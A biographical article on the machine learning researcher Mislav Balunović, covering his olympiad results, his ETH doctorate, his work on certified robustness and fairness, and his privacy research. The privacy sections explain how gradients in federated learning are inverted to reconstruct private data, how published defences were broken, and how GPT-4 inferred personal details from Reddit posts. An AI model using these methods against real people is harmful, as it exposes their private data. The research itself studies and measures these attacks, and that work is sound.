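# Mislav Balunović: doctorate at ETH Zurich and research on certified robustness, privacy and the evaluation of language models

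## Education, doctorate and career

Mislav Balunović is a machine learning researcher from Croatia who received his doctorate from ETH Zurich in 2024. His research falls into three overlapping periods. He first worked on mathematical guarantees that neural networks behave as they should, then on how machine learning systems leak private data. Since 2024 he has mostly tested language models and AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. His work from the later periods includes a study in which language models inferred personal details of Reddit users from their posts, and two benchmarks, AgentDojo for the security of agents and MathArena for mathematics.

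### Proving and testing

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its input is also numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. These pass through a series of layers, each of which takes weighted sums and applies a simple rule to them, and the output is a set of scores for the possible answers. Training gradually adjusts the parameters until the scores are right for most of a large set of examples. A language model is a neural network trained on text to predict how a passage continues, and it can write by repeating that prediction.

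Nobody writes down the rules that such a function ends up following, so anyone who wants to know whether it has some property, for instance that tiny changes to a photograph never alter the answer, has to find out afterwards by testing or by proof. A single failed test shows that the property does not hold, but a thousand successful ones do not show that it does, because there are far too many inputs to try. If each pixel in a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels can stay as it is or move one step up or down in brightness, there are 3 to the power of 784 variants, a number with 375 digits.

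A proof covers all the variants in one calculation. Suppose a simple network computes the score 2x − y + 0.5 and answers "cat" whenever the score is above zero. Let x lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and y anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4. The score is lowest when x is smallest and y is largest, which gives 0.8 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. That is above zero, so the network answers "cat" for all of the infinitely many inputs in these ranges. A proof that a model has a stated property for every input in a given set is called a certificate. A weaker, statistical kind of certificate gives a bound that holds with a stated high probability.

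A proof method can fail to certify a property that holds. Suppose a network copies an input x, anywhere between 0 and 1, into two units a and b, and computes a − b + 0.5. The score is always 0.5. But a method that tracks only the range of each unit loses the fact that a and b are equal. It includes the impossible case of a = 0 with b = 1, calculates a lowest score of −0.5, and so cannot certify that the score is always positive. Unlike a failed test, a failed proof therefore doesn't necessarily show a flaw in the network, because the method may be too crude. A certificate also covers only the property and the inputs that someone has managed to define mathematically. This is easy for the brightness of pixels. It is much harder to define when an argument in ordinary English is valid, or when an agent has been fooled by a malicious sentence in an email, so researchers mostly rely on tests in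 those cases.

### School, olympiads and degrees

Balunović attended the Gimnazija Matije Mesića, a secondary school in Slavonski Brod in eastern Croatia, and competed in both mathematics and programming. In April 2013, in his third year, he won gold at the national informatics olympiad. The olympiad brought together the 28 most successful pupils from that school year's national contests, according to *Održana 19. Hrvatska informatička olimpijada* from HSIN, the Croatian computing association.

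That July he competed in Colombia at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly world contest for secondary-school pupils with six problems worth seven points each. According to the IMO results, he scored 15 points out of 42, with seven on the first problem, two on the second and six on the fourth. He won a bronze medal, for which the minimum score was 15, according to Žubrinić (2013) in *Domagoj Cevid and Borna Vukorepa won 2 golds*.

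In 2014 he came first in the Croatian selection and went to the IMO in Cape Town, where he scored 29 points and placed 40th, according to the International Mathematical Olympiad. His score was again exactly the threshold for gold, which 49 of the 560 contestants reached (International Mathematical Olympiad, *55th IMO 2014*). He solved four problems completely, for 28 points. The 29th point, which lifted him from silver to gold, was the Croatian team's only point on problem 3. His teammate Paleka (2014) recalled in *55. Međunarodna matematička olimpijada 2014. g* that this geometry problem was so hard that no one on the team had expected to score on it.

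He was also the only Croatian to solve problem 5. Contestants had to prove that a finite collection of coins, each worth 1/n for some positive whole number n, can always be split into 100 or fewer groups worth at most 1 each if the coins' total value is at most 99½. Paleka considered it a combinatorics problem presented as number theory to satisfy the regulations.

Balunović left before the medals were awarded. After the second day of problems, he flew to Taiwan for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the equivalent contest in programming, where he won one of Croatia's two silver medals against some 300 students from 81 countries, according to Croatia Week's *Croatians Claim 3 Medals at 26th International Olympiad in Informatics*. INSAIT, the Bulgarian research institute where he later worked, lists two IOI silvers in his profile, *Dr. Mislav Balunović*, but gives no year for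 the other.

Balunović later tested language models on olympiad problems. On his homepage, he attributes his interest in AI for mathematics to his experience at the two olympiads.

After school, he studied mathematics at the University of Zagreb, where he earned a bachelor's degree, and then completed a master's in computer science at ETH Zurich. His master's thesis won the ETH Medal, the university's prize for outstanding theses. His homepage lists undated internships at Twitter, Facebook and SigOpt, a company that made software for tuning machine learning models.

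### The SRI Lab and the doctorate

At ETH he joined the Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems Lab (SRI Lab), led by the computer scientist Martin Vechev. The lab belongs to the university's institute for programming languages and systems, a field in which researchers have long proved properties of programs. It now works mainly on controlling, securing and reliably evaluating large language models, and on applying them to mathematics and code. It still works on certificates of robustness and fairness, and also on quantum computing and privacy in federated learning, a training method in which users keep their data and send only computed updates.

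Members of the SRI Lab have also co-founded six companies. According to the lab, the security company Snyk acquired DeepCode and Invariant Labs, and the accounting firm PwC acquired ChainSecurity, which audits programs on blockchains. The other three are LatticeFlow, LogicStar and NetFabric. Several of the founders have written papers with Balunović. Pavol Bielik, who co-wrote the first paper on Balunović's list, is now chief technology officer (CTO) of LatticeFlow, and Petar Tsankov, who worked with Balunović on smart contracts, is its chief executive. Mark Niklas Müller, the first author of a 2021 paper on certified robustness, became CTO of LogicStar.

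His first papers were about logic and programs. The *publications* list on Balunović's homepage begins in 2018 with *Learning to Solve SMT Formulas*. An SMT formula combines logical connectives with arithmetic or other theories, as in "x + y is greater than 3, and either x is below 1 or y is even". A solver looks for values that make the formula true or shows that none exist, and the paper applies machine learning to this task. *DL2* (2019) applies logic to neural networks, both to train them and to query trained ones. In a third paper, also from 2019, Balunović and his co-authors had a fuzzer learn from symbolic execution to test smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs to try to make it fail. Symbolic execution is slower but more thorough. It runs the code with algebraic symbols instead of concrete inputs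 and solves for the inputs that lead to a given line. Fuzzing is a form of testing and symbolic execution is closely related to proof, so he had worked with both approaches before most of his papers on neural networks.

His doctoral thesis, *Formal and Statistical Certification of Robustness and Fairness for AI* (2024), has 111 pages and is number 30215 in ETH's dissertation series. The library record lists three supervisors: Vechev, Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University and Mario Fritz of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany. Fredrikson and Fritz were more likely external examiners, since INSAIT names only Vechev as his adviser and neither of them co-wrote any of the papers on his list. The thesis title covers both absolute and statistical certificates but not privacy, the subject of about half the papers on his list from 2022 to 2024.

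### Co-authors

In August 2025, Balunović's own publication list contained 28 papers, nine of them with him as first author. It omitted two 2025 papers that appear in the bibliography *Mislav Balunovic*: *ToolFuzz*, on testing the tools of AI agents, and *The Open Proof Corpus*, on mathematical proofs by language models. That bibliography has 37 entries because it includes his thesis and counts several preprints twice. The counts below follow his own list and include everyone who wrote at least three papers with him.

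| Co-author | Joint papers | Years | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin Vechev | 27 | 2018–2025 | all periods |
| Nikola Jovanović | 8 | 2022–2025 | all periods |
| Anian Ruoss | 5 | 2020–2022 | robustness and fairness |
| Dimitar I. Dimitrov | 5 | 2022–2023 | data leaks in federated learning; fairness |
| Robin Staab | 5 | 2022–2025 | privacy; EU rules on AI |
| Mark Vero | 5 | 2023–2025 | privacy; EU rules on AI |
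| Maximilian Baader | 4 | 2019–2022 | robustness and fairness |
| Marc Fischer | 4 | 2019–2024 | logic; fairness; AI agents |
| Gagandeep Singh | 3 | 2019–2021 | robustness |
| Jasper Dekoninck | 3 | 2025 | mathematics |
| Ivo Petrov | 3 | 2025 | mathematics |

Balunović's co-authors changed with his research topic. Ruoss, Baader and Singh worked with him on certified robustness and wrote no papers with him after 2022. Dimitrov, Staab and Vero joined him for the work on privacy, and Dekoninck and Petrov for the work on mathematics. Apart from Vechev, only Jovanović co-wrote papers with him in all three periods, on certified training, text leakage and olympiad problems. AgentDojo is the only paper without Vechev, and its senior author was Florian Tramèr, another ETH professor. Dimitar I. Dimitrov is easy to confuse with Dimitar K. Dimitrov, an earlier doctoral student in the same lab who went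 on to ChainSecurity and has no paper with Balunović.

### After the doctorate

Sources disagree about what Balunović did next. The SRI Lab lists him among its former members as "Co-founder and CTO at Invariant Labs", a company that built tools to make AI agents secure. It spun out of ETH in 2024, and Snyk announced its purchase of the company on 24 June 2025 for an undisclosed price, according to SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025).

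However, Balunović does not appear on Invariant Labs' undated team page, *About*, which lists Marc Fischer as chief executive, Luca Beurer-Kellner as CTO, and Vechev and Tramèr as advisers. The announcement of Snyk's purchase of Invariant Labs names the same four people as the company's leaders.

Part of the lab's version may still be right. A company directory, parsers.vc's *Invariant Labs*, summarises a news item that credits the founding to Vechev, Tramèr and "three of their graduates". It does not name the three, but Fischer and Beurer-Kellner would account for two, and Balunović, who published two papers on the security of agents with both men in 2024, is an obvious candidate for the third. On his homepage he claims less than the lab does, mentioning time in industry "working on securing AI agents at a startup" without naming the startup or giving his title. Most likely he helped to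 start the company and left early. The lab lists him as CTO, but the company's own page contradicts this and is the more reliable source on its officers.

By the spring of 2025 he was back in research. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) lists his affiliations as ETH Zurich and INSAIT, a research institute for computer science and AI at Sofia University in Bulgaria. The paper does not mention Invariant Labs, so he had probably left before the sale to Snyk. Vechev has the same two affiliations in the paper, and Nikola Konstantinov, a co-author from the work on data leaks, is also on INSAIT's faculty. INSAIT lists Balunović as a research scientist for AI in mathematics. On his homepage, whose latest news dates from May 2025, he writes of mathematics that "the right approach starts with reliable evaluation", and wants to combine the informal reasoning of language models with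 formal solvers. He is also still interested in proof, and hopes to use formal methods to guarantee the safety of AI agents.

A June 2026 profile on an aggregator site lists him as a Senior Research Scientist at Google DeepMind. That profile is the only source for the claim. Neither his homepage nor his INSAIT page mentions the post, although the homepage has had no news since May 2025, so one would hardly expect to find it there. There is some indirect evidence that he moved on from his earlier work. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes how MathArena grew from a set of olympiad problems into a platform for research mathematics. Its authors include four of the five people who wrote the original MathArena paper, but not Balunović, who was that paper's first author. His absence is consistent with a change of employer but does not indicate who the new employer is.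 The joint post at ETH Zurich and INSAIT remains the last that first-hand sources confirm.

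## Proving that neural networks are robust and fair

Most of Balunović's early papers on neural networks concern adversarial examples. These are inputs, usually images, changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but that a network then gets wrong. To prove that a network can withstand such changes, researchers must define which changes they allow. Usually, each pixel value may change by at most a small amount ε. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, so ε = 2/255 lets each red, green and blue value in a colour photograph change by up to two steps. A network is robust on an image if it gives the right answer for every allowed version.

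### Accurate networks and provable ones

Ordinary training lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong a network's answers are. Robust training is meant to lower the worst loss that any allowed change could cause. No known method can calculate this worst loss exactly and stay fast as networks grow, so researchers approximate it. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) describes the two main approximations as a lower bound and an upper bound on the worst loss.

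Adversarial training runs an attack on each training image and trains the network on the altered image that the attack finds. A better attack might find an image with a higher loss, so the loss used in training is only a lower bound on the worst case. Certified training instead minimises an upper bound, a loss that no allowed change to the image can exceed. Adversarial training produces fairly accurate networks that resist known attacks, but verifiers, the programs that try to prove robustness, often can't prove much about them. Certified training produces networks that are easier to certify but less accurate, because it also penalises errors on layer outputs that no allowed change could produce.

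Those impossible outputs come from the convex relaxation, a simple convex shape that contains every value a layer can produce. Take the function f(x) = ReLU(x) − x/2, with x between −1 and 1. ReLU, which most of the networks discussed here use, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. So f(x) equals x/2 when x is positive and −x/2 when it is negative, and its true range is 0 to 0.5. Suppose someone wants to prove that f is always greater than −0.1.

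Interval bounds, the crude method from the previous section, track only ranges. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and x/2 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so f must lie between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. A tighter relaxation keeps the link between ReLU(x) and x by placing ReLU(x) between two parallel lines, x/2 and x/2 + 1/2. Subtracting x/2 from both lines leaves 0 and 0.5, the exact range of f, which proves the property.

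### COLT

Balunović and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, tried to get the advantages of both kinds of training with a method called COLT, or convex layerwise adversarial training. COLT runs an attack, but the attack searches inside a convex relaxation instead of among real images. It works through the network one layer at a time:

1. For a training image x, calculate a convex relaxation C of everything that layer l can output when x changes by at most ε.
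2. Search C for the point z that gives the highest loss when the later layers process it.
3. Adjust the later layers to lower the loss at z, with layer l and everything before it frozen.
4. After training on many images in this way, freeze the next layer as well and start again from there.

In symbols, the method looks for

min over θ of E [ max over z in C(x) of L(h(z), y) ]

where h stands for the later layers, θ for their parameters, y for the correct answer, L for the loss and E for the average over the training examples. If C is simply the set of allowed images, this is ordinary adversarial training.

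In the example above, suppose a layer turns x into two numbers, a = ReLU(x) and b = x. When C is a relaxation, the two parallel lines allow a = −0.5 together with b = −1, although ReLU never returns a negative number. No attack on real inputs could produce this pair, but COLT can find it and train the later layers to handle it. This helps because a proof based on the relaxation has to cover the impossible points too, and fails if the later layers get any of them wrong.

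The search may miss the worst point, so training with COLT does not prove that a network is robust. A separate verifier produces the certificates after training. Balunović and Vechev say in the instructions for their code that certifying all 10,000 test images can take several days, although users can divide the work among several machines. Certification also requires Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program with free academic licences.

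The main test was on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. With ε = 2/255, Balunović and Vechev reported an accuracy of 78.4% and a certified accuracy of 60.5%, against 71.5% and 54.0% for the best concurrent result. Of the 10,000 test images, the network classified about 7,840 correctly, and the verifier proved about 6,050 of those robust; the other 1,790 or so may or may not be robust. The lab's page still shows an earlier version of the results, with an accuracy of 78.8% and a certified accuracy of 58.1%.

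COLT kept its lead when other researchers reran it. *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared several methods on the same network architecture. At 2/255, COLT reached 80.0% accuracy and 58.6% certified accuracy, compared with 58.0% and 47.8% for training with interval bounds. At 8/255 the lead was much smaller, with COLT certifying 26.7% of the images and interval training 24.9%. Xu and colleagues then added a term to COLT's loss that keeps the network's output stable around images it misclassifies. This raised certified accuracy at 2/255 to 62.8% but lowered accuracy to 77.7%.

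### The paradox of certified training

A simpler approach than COLT is to train the network to lower the upper bound given by the tightest computationally feasible relaxation. In practice, this often works worse than training with crude intervals. Balunović and Vechev suspected that tight relaxations make the optimisation harder, and Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues set out to explain why in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021).

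They trained the same network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with each of five relaxations and ε = 0.3, which is 30% of the brightness range. To measure tightness, they applied each relaxation to one normally trained network, plotted the share of images it could certify as ε grew, and took the area under the curve.

| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
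| IBP (interval bounds) | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ (the parallel lines in the example) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Interval bounds were the loosest but gave the best result. They also came first in five of the six combinations of dataset and network the researchers tried. The exception was a network trained on pictures of clothing, where CROWN-IBP (R) led 41.1% to 40.4%.

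By a short theorem, if one relaxation is always at least as tight as another, it can certify every image that the looser one can, for any given network. The best possible network for the tighter relaxation is therefore at least as good as the best one for the looser relaxation. hBox is provably tighter than intervals in this sense, yet it scored three points lower. Networks that score higher with hBox must exist, but training fails to find them.

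Jovanović and colleagues give two reasons. One is that some relaxations make the loss jump. When the input range of a ReLU includes zero, CROWN bounds the output from below by 0 if more of the range is negative, and by the input itself if more is positive. Take a network with a single parameter w that computes ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1. The true minimum is 1 for every w from −1 to 1. CROWN gives exactly 1 while w is at or below 0, but once w passes 0, the bound on the ReLU switches to its input and CROWN's lower bound for the network drops to just above 0. Training follows the gradient, which describes only the slope at the current value of w, so it can move the parameters past such a drop and never recover.

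The other reason is sensitivity, or how complicated the bounds become as the weights change. Interval bounds are piecewise linear in the first layer's weights. DeepZ and CROWN divide at every ReLU whose input range includes zero, and later layers combine the resulting fractions and divide again. Their bounds become ratios of polynomials whose degree can grow very quickly. The researchers' formula gives an upper limit of 60,000 for the degree in a network with only three weighted layers of 100 units each. A loss with this structure can have many local optima in which training gets stuck.

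Intervals avoid both problems. Their bounds can be loose, but Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) found in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* that a network can adapt during training until the bounds become tight.

Jovanović and colleagues generated many variants of the existing relaxations to see whether a better design could combine tightness with a smooth loss, but none beat intervals. Correcting one weakness usually made another worse. When they forced CROWN to use a single lower line, for example, a new jump appeared elsewhere, and removing that jump made the relaxation much looser. They also tested the effect of jumps directly by artificially widening the intervals. Training reached a certified accuracy of 81.8% with a few jumps in the bounds, but only 57.0% with many jumps and roughly the same tightness.

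A later experiment is stronger evidence for their explanation. If tight relaxations train poorly because their losses are rough, they should do better when the loss is smoothed. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) averaged the loss over small random changes to the weights, which provably removes the jumps. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, ordinary training had given 91.2% certified accuracy with intervals and 90.0% with DeepPoly, mathematically the same as CROWN. With smoothing, DeepPoly rose to 91.5% and intervals fell to 87.0%. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, smoothed DeepPoly reached 39.0%, compared with 37.7% for ordinary interval training, but at 8/255 it reached only 22.2%, compared with 25.7%. The explanation therefore seems right for small perturbations and incomplete for large ones, and Balauca and colleagues say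 that other factors may contribute to the paradox.

### How far certified training has come

The best methods now combine attacks with interval bounds, so they share COLT's main idea but mostly use a looser relaxation. In the comparison by Balauca and colleagues, the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is 63.2%, from a network with 17.2 million parameters and an overall accuracy of 78.8%. COLT's certified accuracy in 2020 was less than three points lower, at almost the same overall accuracy.

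Better proofs would add little to this result. When the researchers attacked the same network, it still classified 64.4% of the images correctly, so a perfect verifier could certify at most 1.2 points more. Most of the remaining errors come from the network rather than the verifier, and reducing them will take better training or larger networks. On TinyImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, the best network in the comparison reached only 36.0% accuracy and 27.7% certified accuracy, even though ε was just 1/255.

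Tight relaxations could help, but they need a lot of computing resources. On a CIFAR-10 network with 1.25 million parameters, a less demanding form of smoothing with DeepPoly certified 59.3% of images, three percentage points more than the best interval-based method tested on that network. Balauca and colleagues could not use it on the network with 17.2 million parameters because calculating the DeepPoly bounds would have taken too much computation. In the earlier experiments by Jovanović and colleagues, CROWN ran out of memory on a network with only four layers. Modern language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, far more than the largest of these networks.

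De Palma and colleagues say that most researchers still measure robustness by running strong attacks, because verifiers are slow and their bounds loose. They also found that certified training can be useful even without a certificate. Adversarial training with single-step attacks, which take little compute, sometimes fails suddenly, leaving a network that resists those attacks but almost none that take several steps. A certified training method tuned for the purpose prevented this failure. For large perturbations on CIFAR-10, training with interval bounds alone made networks more resistant to attacks than a strong form of adversarial training did.

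### Certificates of fairness

A certificate can also cover changes other than those to pixels. The SRI Lab's *Safe Artificial Intelligence* lists a 2019 paper by Balunović on geometric changes to images, such as rotations. In 2020 he and his co-authors applied the same approach to data about people. A fair model should give the same answer for two loan applicants who differ only in race, just as a robust model should give the same answer for two versions of a photograph that differ slightly in brightness.

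Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, divide the work among three parties. A regulator writes a rule for when two people count as similar. The rule might require that they match in every category except race and that numerical attributes, such as income, differ by no more than a set amount. A data producer trains an encoder, a network that turns each person's record into a list of numbers called a representation and places similar people close together. A data consumer, such as a bank, then trains a classifier on the representations without needing to see the rule.

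The certificate has two parts. The producer calculates the greatest distance ε between a person's representation and that of anyone similar, including people who are not in the data. The consumer then proves that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere within ε of that person's representation, which is again a robustness proof. Both calculations use an exact solver, so the certificate formally guarantees, for one person at a time, that nobody similar would get a different decision.

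On Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, the researchers used a rule that allowed differences in both categories and numerical values. Their method raised the share of people with a certificate from 47.5% to 97.6%, while accuracy fell from 83.3% to 81.3%. On a dataset about law students, the share rose only from 11.6% to 28.9%. The networks were very small, with at most one hidden layer of 20 units, and certification took about a second or less per person.

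Such a guarantee is only as good as the rule it is based on. Ruoss and colleagues point out that a model treating everyone equally badly would pass, and that a regulator may write a biased rule without noticing. The certificate also depends on the data producer being honest.

*Fair Normalizing Flows* deals with fairness between groups instead. It aims to learn a representation from which nobody can recover a sensitive attribute such as race. Earlier methods trained the encoder against a second network that predicted the attribute, but a stronger network could often still recover it. Adversarial training on images has the same weakness, because a stronger attack may still succeed.

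*Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) illustrates the goal with a simple case. Points in group 0 cluster around (−3, 3) and (3, 3), and points in group 1 around (−3, −3) and (3, −3). The task is to predict whether a point's two coordinates have the same sign. If the encoder reverses both signs for every point in group 1, the two groups land in the same places, so nobody can tell them apart. The task remains easy, because the answer is now "yes" whenever the first coordinate is positive.

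For real data, the method trains a separate encoder for each group. Both are normalizing flows, networks that can run backwards, so every representation corresponds to exactly one possible input from each group. The method can therefore calculate how likely each group is to produce a given representation. The best possible guesser picks the more likely group.

Suppose a guesser answers "group 1" for a share p of group 0 and a share q of group 1. If the groups are equally large, its accuracy is (1 + q − p)/2. Let Δ be the largest difference between the two shares that any guesser can achieve. Then no guesser can be right more than (1 + Δ)/2 of the time, which is 55% if Δ is 0.1. If a bank answers "approve" instead of "group 1", its approval rates for the two groups can likewise differ by at most Δ.

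This guarantee is formal only if the true distribution of each group is known. In practice, researchers have to estimate these distributions from data, and the proof then applies only to the estimates. In experiments by Balunović and colleagues, the calculated limits also held on the real data, although the proof does not guarantee this.

*FARE* (2022) removes this dependence on an estimated distribution, but its guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Its encoder is a decision tree that sorts people into a limited number of cells and gives everyone in a cell the same representation, so any later classifier must treat them alike. If there are two cells and the first contains 60% of one group and 50% of the other, no later classifier can make the groups' approval rates differ by more than ten percentage points. These shares are estimated from a finite sample, so the method adds a margin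 for sampling error. This gives a statistical certificate that limits the unfairness of any later classifier.

Judging by its title, Balunović's thesis probably builds on COLT and at least some of the work on fairness.

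## Showing how private data leaks

While still working on certificates, Balunović began to study privacy, mostly from the attacker's side. His first privacy papers concern federated learning. A participating hospital, for example, sends the server only a gradient, a list of numbers for how each parameter should change to reduce the error on its patients' records. The records stay private only if nobody can reconstruct them from the gradient.

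### What a gradient gives away

In the simplest case, the server can recover the data by division. Suppose a unit in the first layer computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where x₁ and x₂ are the private inputs, and let δ be the rate at which the loss changes as y changes. A small increase in w₁ raises y by x₁ times as much, so the gradient for w₁ is δx₁, and likewise the gradient for w₂ is δx₂. An increase in b raises y by the same amount, so the gradient for b is δ. The server can therefore recover both inputs from a single unit by dividing its weight gradients by its bias gradient, as long as the bias gradient is not zero. For example, if a user sends weight gradients of (1, 1.5) and a bias gradient of 0.5, the server gets x = (2, 3).

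Users often send the average gradient over a batch of several examples, and the shortcut then fails. Suppose the batch also contains the example (4, 1), again with δ = 0.5. Its weight gradients are (2, 0.5), so the averages are (1.5, 1) for the weights and 0.5 for the bias. Dividing the weight averages by the bias average gives (3, 2), the midpoint of the two examples rather than either person's data.

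Deeper networks are harder to attack if they don't begin with a layer of this kind. Many image networks start with convolutional layers, which apply the same few weights at every position in the image. Each gradient then adds up contributions from all positions, so even a single image has its parts mixed together. Division at a later linear layer reveals only the numbers that entered that layer, and the attacker still has to find the image that produced them. *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching* (2022) addresses this by solving a system of equations for each layer, but leaves open how to handle batches.

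Most attackers instead search for the user's data. They start with a random input, calculate the gradient it would produce, and adjust the input to bring that gradient closer to the one the user sent. The server can do this because it has its own copy of the network.

### The best possible attacker

By 2021 there were several such attacks, which differed in how they compared gradients and what they assumed about the data. In *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage*, Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) worked out the best attack, allowing for a user who disguises the gradient before sending it, for example by adding random noise. Let x be the private input and g the gradient that the server receives. The user's defence determines p(g|x), the probability of receiving g if the input was x. The best attack also depends on p(x), the probability of the input before anyone has seen a gradient.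 If the inputs are photographs, p(x) is high for images with smooth areas and very low for random static.

The attacker succeeds if the guess lands within a small distance of x. The best guess is therefore the point whose neighbourhood is most likely to contain x, given g. By Bayes' rule, p(x|g) is proportional to p(g|x) times p(x). As the allowed distance shrinks to zero, the best guess becomes the x that maximises

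log p(g|x) + log p(x)

The first term is higher when an input fits the gradient better, and the second is higher when the input is more plausible on its own. Suppose an image of static scores −2 on the first and −9 on the second, while a picture of a dog scores −4 and −3. The totals are −11 and −7, so the attacker chooses the dog, even though the static fits the gradient better.

The earlier attacks approximate this one. Deep Leakage from Gradients, from 2019, looks for the input whose gradient is closest to g. That is the best strategy if the noise is Gaussian and all inputs are equally likely, because log p(g|x) is then a constant minus the squared distance divided by 2σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Inverting Gradients, from 2020, instead compares the directions of the two gradients and assumes that smooth images are more likely.

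Knowing the defence helps the attacker most when the defence is unusual. In one test, the defence set a random half of the gradient to zero and added Gaussian noise to the rest. An approximation of the best possible attack reconstructed handwritten digits with a score of 18.4 decibels on a standard measure of how closely two images match, compared with 16.7 for the next best attack. When the defence only added Gaussian noise, the approximation did no better than an attack using plain distance, as the theory predicts.

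Balunović and colleagues also broke three published defences. PRECODE adds randomness late in the network but leaves the first layer's gradients intact, so the division described above recovered the images perfectly in a fully connected network. Soteria disguises the gradients of a single layer, so the researchers ignored that layer and used the others. ATS distorts the training images, but an existing attack could still recover large parts of them early in training. Networks generally leaked most in the first steps of training, so the researchers recommend testing defences throughout training instead of only at the end. Their attacks on Soteria and ATS used one image at a time, which is the easiest case.

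### Text and tables

For text, a language model can supply p(x). *LAMP* (Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Matching gradients alone tends to find the right words in the wrong order, because "nice weather is" and "weather is nice" can produce similar gradients. LAMP therefore alternates between adjusting the guess to fit the gradient and moving words around, keeping a move if it improves a combined score for gradient fit and natural language. From the gradient for "i also believe that resident evil is not it", it recovered "i also believe that resident resident resident evil not it". On a set of short sentences, LAMP scored 51.9 out of 100 for recovered pairs of neighbouring words, compared with 10.2 for the best earlier attack.

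Errors are harder to spot in reconstructed tables than in reconstructed photographs, because a row such as "male, 18, white" looks plausible even when it is wrong. In *TabLeak*, Vero, Balunović and colleagues (2022) ran the search many times from different starting points and trusted the values on which the runs agreed. In batches of 128 rows, this identified a quarter of the private data with an accuracy above 90%.

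Differential privacy limits the size of each gradient and adds noise. It gives a mathematical guarantee of privacy, much as a certificate does for robustness, but the noise usually makes the trained model less accurate. Balunović and colleagues tested adding noise without limiting the size of the gradients. The strongest noise they tried cut a grammar classifier's score from 0.557 to 0.364, where 1 is perfect, but a version of LAMP still scored 29.4 for recovering pairs of words.

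### Inferring personal details from Reddit posts

These attacks require access to the gradients, which normally only the server has, but anyone can use a language model to analyse public posts. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested how well such models deduce facts about writers that the text does not state, a task called attribute inference. Balunović was the third of the four authors. In one example, a writer complained about always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre.

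Earlier research on privacy in language models mostly dealt with memorisation, in which a model repeats passages from its training data. Memorisation endangers only people whose data was in the training set, whereas attribute inference works on any text someone gives the model.

The researchers built a dataset of 520 real Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. Two researchers spent a week reading the profiles and recording eight attributes where they could infer them. They also rated each label for difficulty and certainty, and kept the 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" of. They could see which forum each comment came from and could use a search engine for the hardest cases, while the nine language models were given only the comments and their dates. In the prompt, the researchers described the task as a guessing game and asked for step-by-step reasoning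 and three guesses for each attribute.

GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 95.2% of the time, though its accuracy varied widely by attribute. Larger models did better than smaller ones. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 got 51% right and the largest got 66%.

| Attribute | Labels | GPT-4's first guess right |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
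| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

Sex has only two options in this dataset and accounts for more than a quarter of the labels. Without it, the overall accuracy falls to about 81%. The score for location is more impressive, because the model had to name the place without a list of options.

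The labelling took 112 hours of human work, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 processed all the profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20, making it roughly 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper. It was this fast partly because the researchers ran eight requests in parallel, but speeding up human labelling in the same way would require hiring more people.

To check whether the models had memorised the profiles, Staab and colleagues took the 720 longest comments, gave each model the first part and asked it to continue word for word. They inspected every continuation that closely resembled the original. These included two well-known jokes, thirteen web addresses and a paragraph of law, all of which probably appear in many places online. The check detects only near-verbatim recall, and the researchers could not run it on Anthropic's Claude models, to which they had limited access.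 Better evidence comes from 525 synthetic comments written for the study, which no model could have seen in training. GPT-4 inferred the hidden attribute in 73.7% of them, although here it also saw the question that each comment answered.

### What the accuracy measures

Staab and colleagues labelled the Reddit profiles themselves to avoid passing personal data to contractors, and they did not check the labels with the users. The headline figure therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with human investigators, and both could misread a profile in the same way. A second labeller went over about a quarter of the dataset to test the labels' reliability. The labellers agreed on 222 of the 246 labels where both were at least quite certain, and GPT-4's first guess matched the agreed label in 92.7% of those 222 cases. The team also tested GPT-4 on Twitter accounts from a 2018 competition whose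 data included each user's gender. GPT-4 got 90.2% right, while the best competitor, a model trained for the task, had reached 82.2% on a different sample.

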